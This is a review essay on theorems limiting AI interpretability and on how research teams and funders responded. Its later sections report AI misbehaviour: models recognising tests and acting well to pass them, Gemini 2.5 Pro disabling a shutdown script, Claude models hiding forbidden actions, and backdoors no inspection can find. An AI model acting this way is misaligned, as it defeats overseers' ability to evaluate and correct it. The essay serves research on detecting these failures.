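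It is much less clear that trained networks contain hard cases. The clique proof uses a network whose connections are chosen to match an arbitrary graph, and ordinary training does not obviously produce such a pattern. Blum and Rivest's theorem about training turned out to have little bearing on large networks, partly because large networks have many weight settings that work well. Large models may similarly have many small sufficient circuits, which would make one easier to find, though not necessarily the smallest.

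The comparison with training is only partly reassuring, however. Testing a network on new data shows whether training worked, but testing a circuit on new data doesn't show whether a circuit half the size exists. Heuristics for finding the smallest circuit could therefore be failing badly without anyone noticing, as the comparison on GPT-2 Small suggests.

For safety, finding the smallest circuit may not be worth the effort. If a circuit has 400 edges when 300 would do, researchers have somewhat more to read. It is a much bigger problem if the circuit matches the model on every input they try, but another part of the model takes over on other inputs. Ruling this out means checking the circuit globally. Barceló and colleagues' result that even checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, and so hard in the worst case, is closer to this problem than any theorem about minimality. The circuits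 that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling show that a few tests are a poor substitute for such a check, even close to the original inputs. Their proofs show that checking is possible for some small networks within small regions of inputs. Nobody has done the same for a large language model over the range of inputs users might give it.

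## Proofs that explanations are not unique, or cannot be both short and faithful

Someone with unlimited computing power could find the smallest circuit in any network by trying them all, but other theorems would still limit what that person could learn. Some show that many different explanations fit the same network equally well. Others show that popular scores for input features cannot be used to answer certain simple questions about a model, or that no short description matches a complex model on every input. Each theorem rules out an explanation with some ideal property. Some writers have gone on to conclude that the most valuable abilities of AI systems are unexplainable.

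### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Its main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. A mechanistic explanation of this network consists of an algorithm, which is a set of logic gates that together compute XOR, and a location for each gate among the neurons. More than one algorithm is possible. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", which takes an OR gate and an AND gate, or as "a without b, or b without a", which has different intermediate steps.

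Many researchers find a circuit and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

A neuron can be interpreted in several ways because someone has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as 1, and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do.

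Other researchers start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, suppose the algorithm is "a or b, but not both", built from an OR gate and an AND gate. When only a is on, the OR gate gives 1 and the AND gate gives 0, so the output is 1. Changing the AND gate's value to the one it takes when both inputs are on would make the output 0. The network passes this test if its output also becomes 0 when the activations of the supposed AND neurons are copied from a run with both inputs on. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

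As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit-first method, and fewer than 2% did under the algorithm-first method. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

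The circuit counts overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues did not require circuits to be minimal, so a working circuit and the same circuit with a useless neuron added count as two. But such duplicates do not explain how two different algorithms could pass every test in the same network. The networks are also tiny, and a model that has to do many things with limited space may leave less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales.

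One reply is that several explanations can be valid at once. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, for example, use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and it is a good answer for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, as long as the explanations agree on every case that matters. But in a large model, researchers can test only a sample of cases. Suppose a chatbot refuses every harmful request in a test. It may be detecting harm, or just certain words that those requests contain. Both explanations fit the test, but they predict different behavior when someone rephrases a request. More tests can separate these two explanations, unlike the rival accounts of the XOR network, which no interchange test could separate.

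People who want a single explanation need stricter criteria than simplicity, which did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron justifies rejecting a different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out have no effect, and checking it with several kinds of evidence.

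### Matching almost any algorithm to any network

An interchange test requires a map that specifies where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network's activations. Many researchers use linear maps, which in effect rotate the axes of the activation space, so that a variable can be a direction instead of a set of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes every interchange test on any network, if five assumptions hold:

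- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Since every input produces its own pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activations, compute the value the algorithm would have computed, and present it as a variable of the network. When a researcher replaces that value with another, the map can supply activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map itself carries out the algorithm's computation, so passing the test reveals nothing about how the network computes.

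The theorem does not cover networks that fail at the task, but Sutter and colleagues also matched an algorithm to such networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a name-completion task like the one Anani and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small. The algorithm checks the order of the two names and then picks one. With non-linear maps, it reached 100% accuracy on the interchange tests even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. An untrained model's activations still contain the names and their order, so the map can solve the task itself.

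Non-linear maps also removed a difference between layers that had been found earlier with linear maps. In a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of items either both match or both differ, linear maps found the algorithm's variables easily in the early layers but not in the third. With non-linear maps, every layer looked about equally good. But trainable maps have limits. For one algorithm, which starts by copying the first item, no map did better than about 50%, probably because the non-linear ones were too small.

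Researchers can respond to the theorem by restricting the maps. Linear maps matched the name-completion algorithm almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and during training their accuracy roughly followed the model's, as it should if the method detects something the network has learned. But the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some information is not encoded that way. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests they too can partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear results but admit they cannot justify this formally, and they recommend choosing the map case by case. As with disentanglement, the data do not single out one description, so researchers have to add an assumption and find separate evidence for it.

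Testing on new data is another defense. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. A researcher who reports a match should test the map on new inputs and try the same method on an untrained network. If the method succeeds there too, the match is not evidence of what training produced.

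### Scores for input features

Feature attribution methods score each input feature for its contribution to one decision, but they do not describe the network's internal algorithm. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the model's output with its output on a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. People use the scores to answer practical questions. For example, researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took scores near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

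Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, proved that such conclusions do not follow in general. Their theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the scores φⱼ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on the input x and its average output on the baseline:

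Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions, one per feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's credit rating, and answers by looking only at income's score. Let s be the user's worst-case probability of answering correctly across models where the rating rises, and t the same across models where it falls. The theorem is that s + t ≤ 1. Tossing a coin reaches this bound (½ + ½), as does always answering "raise" (1 + 0), so by this measure using the score is no better than ignoring the model.

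An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline income be 0 and the applicant's income be 2. One model's rating equals the income. Another's rises by 3 per unit up to an income of 1, then falls by 1 per unit. Both ratings are 0 at the baseline and 2 for the applicant, so any complete method gives income a score of 2 in both models. But a little more income would raise the first rating and lower the second. The score reflects the total change in rating between the baseline and the applicant, while the user is asking how the rating changes near the applicant's income.

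The theorem assumes that the possible models are rich enough to include such pairs. For any behavior the user asks about near the applicant, there must be models that behave that way there but follow different straight lines elsewhere. The baseline must also include values outside the region the user asks about. ReLU networks easily meet the first condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

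This is a worst-case result, so networks trained on real data might still be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used attribution methods to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image questions concerned single pixels, whereas people usually use attribution to find important regions, so the image result is less worrying than it sounds.

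Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help, one can raise the income and see whether the rating improves. They calculate how many random trials will probably reveal whether a model is sensitive to a group of features, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, ten features take about 20,000 trials. By the same formula, one feature takes about five trials and 20 features take about 200 million. Direct testing therefore works well for a few features but is impractical for every pixel of a photograph. They say this method is certain to work for some questions, and they hope others will find faster methods.

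In 2022, Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju proved a no-free-lunch theorem for explanation methods that perturb the input, again including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues summarize it as showing that there is always some neighborhood of inputs where the explanation does not match the model. For example, the curve x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3, so a straight line that fits it well near one point fits badly near the other. Han and colleagues' theorem is harder to dismiss than Wolpert's, which averages over all possible problems, because it requires only that the model be more complicated than its explanation. The practical response is to choose a method that is accurate in the region of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is more troubling because it shows that complete and linear methods can fail even immediately around the input.

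A different problem arises when two features carry nearly the same information, such as a person's height in centimeters and in inches, because two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts centimeters first for one model and inches first for the other, a stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete ranking (in a different sense from Bilodeau and colleagues') always puts one above the other. The core proof is a four-line contradiction, which a computer has checked in Lean. As with Arrow's theorem, giving up one condition removes the contradiction. Little is lost here by giving up completeness, because a ranking that allows ties can sensibly treat the two measurements of height as equally important.

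### The length of a complete explanation

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. Rao measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The "complexity gap theorem" is that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs on at least one input. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

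The theorem therefore adds very little to the definition. It guarantees only one mistake, so an explanation of an image classifier could be right about every possible image except one. A large network can also have low complexity. For example, a network with a billion weights that computes parity has a very short complete explanation: count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. No algorithm can calculate K(f) for every f, so researchers usually cannot tell how large the gap is.

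Rao tries to prove that the errors can be large, at least for a random yes-or-no function of n bits, which is a table of 2ⁿ random answers. Rao's theorem is that every explanation even slightly shorter than the table is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false, because an explanation can store 60% of the table and give the more common of the remaining answers for every other input. It is then wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all inputs. The proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table. Goldblum and colleagues found that real data are far more compressible than random tables, so even the corrected theorem has little bearing on trained networks.

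Rao also claims that explanations of a model's behavior near one input can be extremely short. The proof divides the neighborhood around that input into small regions and gives each a constant answer, but it does not count the bits needed to store those answers. The proof works only if the neighborhood is so small that the model's output hardly changes within it. Explanations of a neighborhood may still be much shorter than explanations of the whole model, but this proof does not show how much shorter.

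Rao concludes from these results that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error, and that some proposed rules may be impossible to satisfy. That objection would be fair against a law that required a short and perfect description of a complex model, but laws can require less. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024), requires checks for possible biases in high-risk systems. An auditor can discover that a hiring model gives women lower scores without describing everything else the model does.

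Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the argument. They prove a "quadrilemma" in which four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the AI does it well, the explanation is completely faithful, and a person can understand it. Their only assumption about understanding is that nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read.

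Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the AI gives output y for input x, and let e be a completely faithful explanation of its behavior on x, meaning a text from which a computer can calculate all these probabilities as precisely as desired. If |e| is the number of characters in e, and each takes at most L bits, then

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant. The first term is small when the AI gives y a high probability, which is how Suzuki and Wang measure good performance.

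The inequality comes from data compression. A program that contains the explanation can calculate the probability of every output and give likely outputs short codes, so it can identify y from a code of about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program.

The bound is much weaker than the word "quadrilemma" suggests. A program can always produce y by storing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. For a chatbot's 500-word answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than 500 words, which anyone can read in a few minutes. Suzuki and Wang note that a complete explanation of the AI's behavior on all inputs must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input, but that minimum is still only about the length of one output. They also calculate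 that the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up 56 billion bits at 8 bits each, while a person reading without a break would get through about four billion bits a year. This shows that nobody can read the weights, but it does not show that every complete explanation is that long.

Their conclusion is probably correct for a simpler reason. Suppose a model correctly answers a million unrelated questions, each with four equally plausible answers. There are 4^1,000,000 possible sets of answers, so a description that determines the right one will usually need about two million bits. A complete explanation of a large language model would therefore have to contain nearly every fact stored in the model. But "the model looks up the capital in a stored list of countries" could be a good explanation of how it answers a question about France's capital, even though the explanation doesn't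 include the list.

Suzuki and Wang accept this. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use. Their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave limits on approximate ones to future work.

### From incomplete to useless

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites the complexity gap theorem and defends the stronger claim that the valuable abilities of large language models are exactly the ones that human-readable rules cannot capture. If a set of such rules completely described a language model, the rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s, built from if-then rules that engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that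 no such set of rules exists.

This treats the expert systems people built as if they were every possible set of rules. The engineers had to rely on experts who often could not put their skills into words. Cheng illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle and force for each cut depend continuously on each other and on the ox, and Cheng argues that no number of if-then rules could capture such a skill. Interpretability researchers can instead inspect and alter a network that already has the skill, so the failure of interviews in the 1980s is weak evidence about what these researchers can find.

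A language model is also a program made of exact arithmetic instructions, so a complete set of rules for it exists, however closely its variables depend on one another. If Cheng replied that nobody can read billions of weights, the argument would again be about length, and it would not show that the valuable abilities are the ones that can't be explained. A model's method for adding numbers might fit on one page while a full account of its word choices takes up millions, but the short explanation would not make the addition less valuable.

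Cheng grants that partial explanations from interpretability research have scientific value and can narrow "the most dangerous blind spots". Cheng's main practical advice is to restrict what AI systems can do, for example with permission controls, instead of trusting that they are aligned. This may be wise because current explanations are poor, but better methods could improve them.

Demichelis is also pessimistic about complete transparency, but explains why an incomplete account can be better than a complete one. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, an empire's mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire itself, and later generations find it useless. A map is helpful because it leaves things out. Demichelis also repeats a legend about Alfred Korzybski, who coined the phrase "the map is not the territory". In the legend, soldiers under his command died in the First World War because their map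 did not show an enemy machine gun.

Safety researchers face the same risk. Their account of a model can omit nearly every fact the model has learned, but it must include anything that would make the model behave dangerously. The theorems about length do not show that such an account must be long, but they also provide no way to check that it omits nothing dangerous.

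## How interpretability researchers and funders have responded

The best-known interpretability teams have changed direction since 2025, mainly citing disappointing experiments and an urgent need to check the models that companies already sell. There is little public evidence that a theorem about circuits or explanations changed anyone's plans. But some critics use similar reasoning to argue that full understanding is out of reach, and a few researchers have chosen weaker goals with the theorems in mind.

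### The test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team could not check directly whether sparse autoencoders found a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an indirect test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find real features, the features should help with some practical task, and they chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

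They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They tested how well each detector handled unfamiliar cases on another 3,850 prompts, which came from different sources and used different tricks.

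The simple baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to labeled examples. The other detectors used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Smith and colleagues expected the sparse autoencoder detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector with a few meaningful features is less able to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

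The linear probe did best, scoring 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors with a single feature could not fit the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe's score on unfamiliar prompts also fell by 0.048, or 0.039 after the further training, when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

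Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this flaw before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such flaws about as well. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", so they were discouraged when promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

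Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They wrote that their own result would not have justified this alone, and cited other groups' failures to beat simple methods at detecting concepts, removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. They speculated that the field had invested too much in the tool, though they still expected it to have some uses. They could not determine why it had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the autoencoders may have missed the concepts that matter.

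Researchers could have learned from identifiability theorems that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 conference, demonstrated this on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. But this evidence also came from an experiment rather than a theorem, and it appeared after Google DeepMind's decision.

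### The pragmatic agenda

In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, and seven colleagues announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and now works directly on problems that matter for safety. It recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that track a larger safety goal. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether another group can discover it. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes.

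One of their main examples comes from Anthropic. Before the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior in its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

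In another example, researchers investigated a model's behavior without needing to look inside it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

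Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for the change: more capable models have made new questions testable, ambitious work has progressed less than they hoped, and most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps. They say they cannot rule out that ambitious goals would succeed with more time. Nanda went further in a 2025 interview, according to its host, Wiblin, and said that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, for technical and practical reasons. This is a forecast based on experience, like De Millo and colleagues' forecast about program verification, and later work could prove it wrong.

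One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so a demand for visible progress may exclude the most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do, because they enjoy it. Their view is a judgment about how to divide researchers between projects, which a theorem about the smallest circuit would not settle.

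### Directions in 2026

Anthropic's team has also shifted in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but over the past year has turned to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift more to demand for this research than to disappointment with the earlier approach. Claude models have carried out unwanted cyberattacks and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Newer models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a less reliable way to catch problems.

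Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behavior, but reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about irrelevant matters such as syntax. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead had one language model describe an activation in words and another try to reconstruct the activation from the description. This method helped Anthropic's auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

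Researchers have also continued to compare trained tools with simple methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons, which need no extra training. The neurons steered models about as well as trained tools. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

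Some researchers still aim for full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argues that this understanding would show whether a safety method works for the right reasons, and so whether it is likely to keep working on future models. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

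That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI trained new models to have simple circuits instead of explaining an existing model. The essay acknowledges this, reports that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, and concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible". The case for trying anyway is that the benefit would be very large.

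Goodfire, an interpretability startup, is also optimistic. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* states the aim of finding problems inside models, tracing them to their causes and fixing them with precise edits. According to Newsroom America's October 2026 summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata has argued in a 26,000-word blog post that networks may be easier to understand than people thought. Other researchers responded with praise and skepticism.

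### Money

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most prominent call for more investment. He argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that companies should not deploy very powerful AI while ignorant of how it works. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, and Amodei urged Google DeepMind, OpenAI and academic researchers to do more.

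Amodei set a goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years. Both require much less than a complete account of a network, so the theorems about complete explanations do not rule them out. Amodei based his optimism on recent experiments. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it hoped to sell interpretability to industries that must explain their decisions.

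Other funders have asked for practical results. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million. The areas included practical uses of interpretability, benchmarks for interpretability methods, and some theoretical work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

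There is little evidence that theorems have influenced funding. People who want more money for the field and people who want less both argue mainly from its track record. A grant decision that cited a theorem would be much better evidence than any of these arguments.

### Arguments about theoretical limits

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott want mechanistic interpretability to get less funding. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking every molecule. They think a useful explanation has to be about a paragraph long, but a modern model's weights take up terabytes. If an explanation that short existed, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Compressing the explanation also loses the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

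This argument is similar to the theorems about the length of explanations, though informal, and it has the same weakness, because a paragraph is an arbitrary limit. Engineers routinely use 500-page manuals, which contain about a megabyte of text, a millionth of a terabyte. Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience, citing researchers who spent months in 2023 finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, only for those parts to work less well when the task's format changed slightly. They call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". The audits of Claude make that claim hard to maintain, but the simple steering used on Sonnet 4.5 is close to the approach they recommend, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual circuits. Hendrycks has a stake in this comparison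 because he helped develop that approach.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, relies on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its behavior, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists usually have no such shortcut. The essay argues that advanced AI will probably be more like an ecosystem, especially as it interacts with a complicated environment. It cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, as a warning to Anthropic.

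A commenter named Erik agreed that nobody could predict an advanced AI's every action without running it, but denied that safety requires such predictions. Anyone who knows roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though people cannot predict its moves. Researchers might similarly discover that an AI checks whether it is still in training and behaves differently when it is not. Erik compared the essay's argument to impossibility results that sometimes do not matter in practice, such as the no-free-lunch theorems.

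Erik's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that irreducibility makes interpretability hopeless. Even according to the essay, simplified models can make reliable predictions of limited scope. Its claim that AI systems are irreducible is also an inference from biology rather than a proven result. The remaining disagreement is about whether researchers can find the important facts in time, which is an empirical question.

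Roman Yampolskiy draws a different practical lesson from impossibility results. In their survey of such results, Brcic and Yampolskiy treat them as warnings for people who work on AI safety and policy, and conclude that some of them rule out any 100% guarantee of security. Yampolskiy has argued elsewhere that developers should not build superintelligent AI without proof that people can control it. This position depends on who should bear the burden of proof, not on any theorem showing that disaster is likely, so someone who accepts small risks from other technologies could accept every theorem and still reject his position.

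The theorems have had a clearer influence on a few research proposals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods of the time found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Méloux had previously counted the rival explanations of small XOR networks, and the 2025 paper calls identifiability essential to understanding why the field is prone to false discoveries. It proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty and tests against alternatives. The proposal does not show that other groups have changed their plans.

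The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has gone furthest in building a research program around worst-case limits. Cryptographic results imply that someone can plant behaviors in a model that no efficient inspection can find. ARC therefore looks for guarantees that are weaker than a proof of safety but still apply to every model of a given kind.

A conjecture that ARC's Eric Neyman published in 2025 illustrates the approach. A reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has roughly one million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, about a thousand of the corresponding outputs should also end in ten zeros. If none do, that would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in the circuit's structure explains it. Neyman conjectured that whenever this happens, in a circuit of any size, there is a fairly short piece of evidence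 for it that a fast checker would accept. The checker may wrongly accept evidence for up to 1% of random circuits. Without that allowance, the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

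## What the cases share, and how to read an intractability result

The Alignment Research Center responded to a theoretical limit by looking for a weaker guarantee. Researchers in several older fields took years to do the same because people first drew conclusions the theorems did not support.

| Case | What researchers proved | What people concluded | What separated the two | Who gained from the stronger reading | What the field did next | What corrected the error |
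|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons (1969) | Single-layer machines with small partial predicates cannot compute parity or connectedness on a large retina | Neural networks are a dead end | The limit to one adjustable layer | Symbolic AI, the rival approach | Most groups had already left, and few returned before 1986 | Backpropagation |
| Training (1988) | No fast method always finds perfect weights for a fixed three-unit network, unless P = NP | Training is too unreliable to build on | Worst-case data and no spare units | Supporters of convex methods, who rarely needed the theorem | Many adopted support vector machines, mostly for other reasons | Large networks that trained well |
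| No free lunch (1990s) | All methods tie when averaged over every possible problem | No general-purpose method can be good | Equal weight on all problems | Opponents of evolution, and authors of doubtful algorithms | Studied which assumptions suit which problems | A sharper theorem, and general-purpose networks |
| Arrow (1951) | No rule for combining rankings meets five conditions | The popular will is meaningless, and welfare economics is dead | The use of rankings alone, and the independence condition | Critics of populism, and social choice theorists | Relaxed the conditions one at a time | Comparisons of welfare between people, and election data |
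| Undecidability (1936, 1953) | No checker always gives the right answer about every program | Nobody can verify or contain an advanced AI | The demand for an answer every time, with no false alarms | Writers who consider advanced AI uncontrollable | Built checkers that give up part of the goal | Verified software, some of it older than the claim |
| Disentanglement (2018) | Images alone do not determine the factors behind them | Unsupervised methods are not worth pursuing | Helpful biases in the data or the model | Developers of weakly supervised methods | Added pairs, times or partial labels | Little needed correcting, since experiments supported the change |
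| Conditional hardness (to 2026) | Some algorithms cannot exist if an unproved hypothesis is true | Those algorithms do not exist | The hypothesis | Newspapers, and the field they publicized | Is rebuilding its results on other hypotheses | Faster algorithms, most of them found by AI |

All these theorems are still correct. People who gained from a strong reading of them may have been sincere, but they had little reason to look for the assumption it left out. In most cases, the correction came when somebody built something that the strong reading had ruled out. Careful rereading of the proof did more to correct the readings of Arrow's theorem and no free lunch, where the dispute was about what the mathematics meant.

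### How the cases differ

Coleman and Mandula's theorem about symmetries in physics ended a line of work almost completely. Dardashti found only one physicist, R. Mirman, who claimed in print in 1969 that such theorems had no physical relevance, and another physicist published a rebuttal two years later. Physicists had grounds for their pessimism, because after the first theorem of this kind, in 1964, several of them had tried to weaken its assumptions, and this work led to stronger theorems.

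Arrow's theorem created a field. Arrow listed his conditions, which gave other economists something to weaken, but that alone does not explain why the field formed. Coleman and Mandula also listed theirs, and few people tried to weaken them. Their list omitted the use of Lie algebras, the assumption that mattered.

*Perceptrons* and the theorem about training were mostly blamed for changes that had other causes. Comparing dates is the best way to detect this, since a theorem cannot explain a departure that came before it, such as that of Widrow's group. The effect of the disentanglement theorem is harder to judge because the same paper also reported a discouraging experiment.

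### Whether the sample is biased

A list of famous cases probably makes pessimism look less justified than it is. People remember theorems that seemed to end a field but did not, and they have less reason to tell stories about theorems that stopped hopeless projects.

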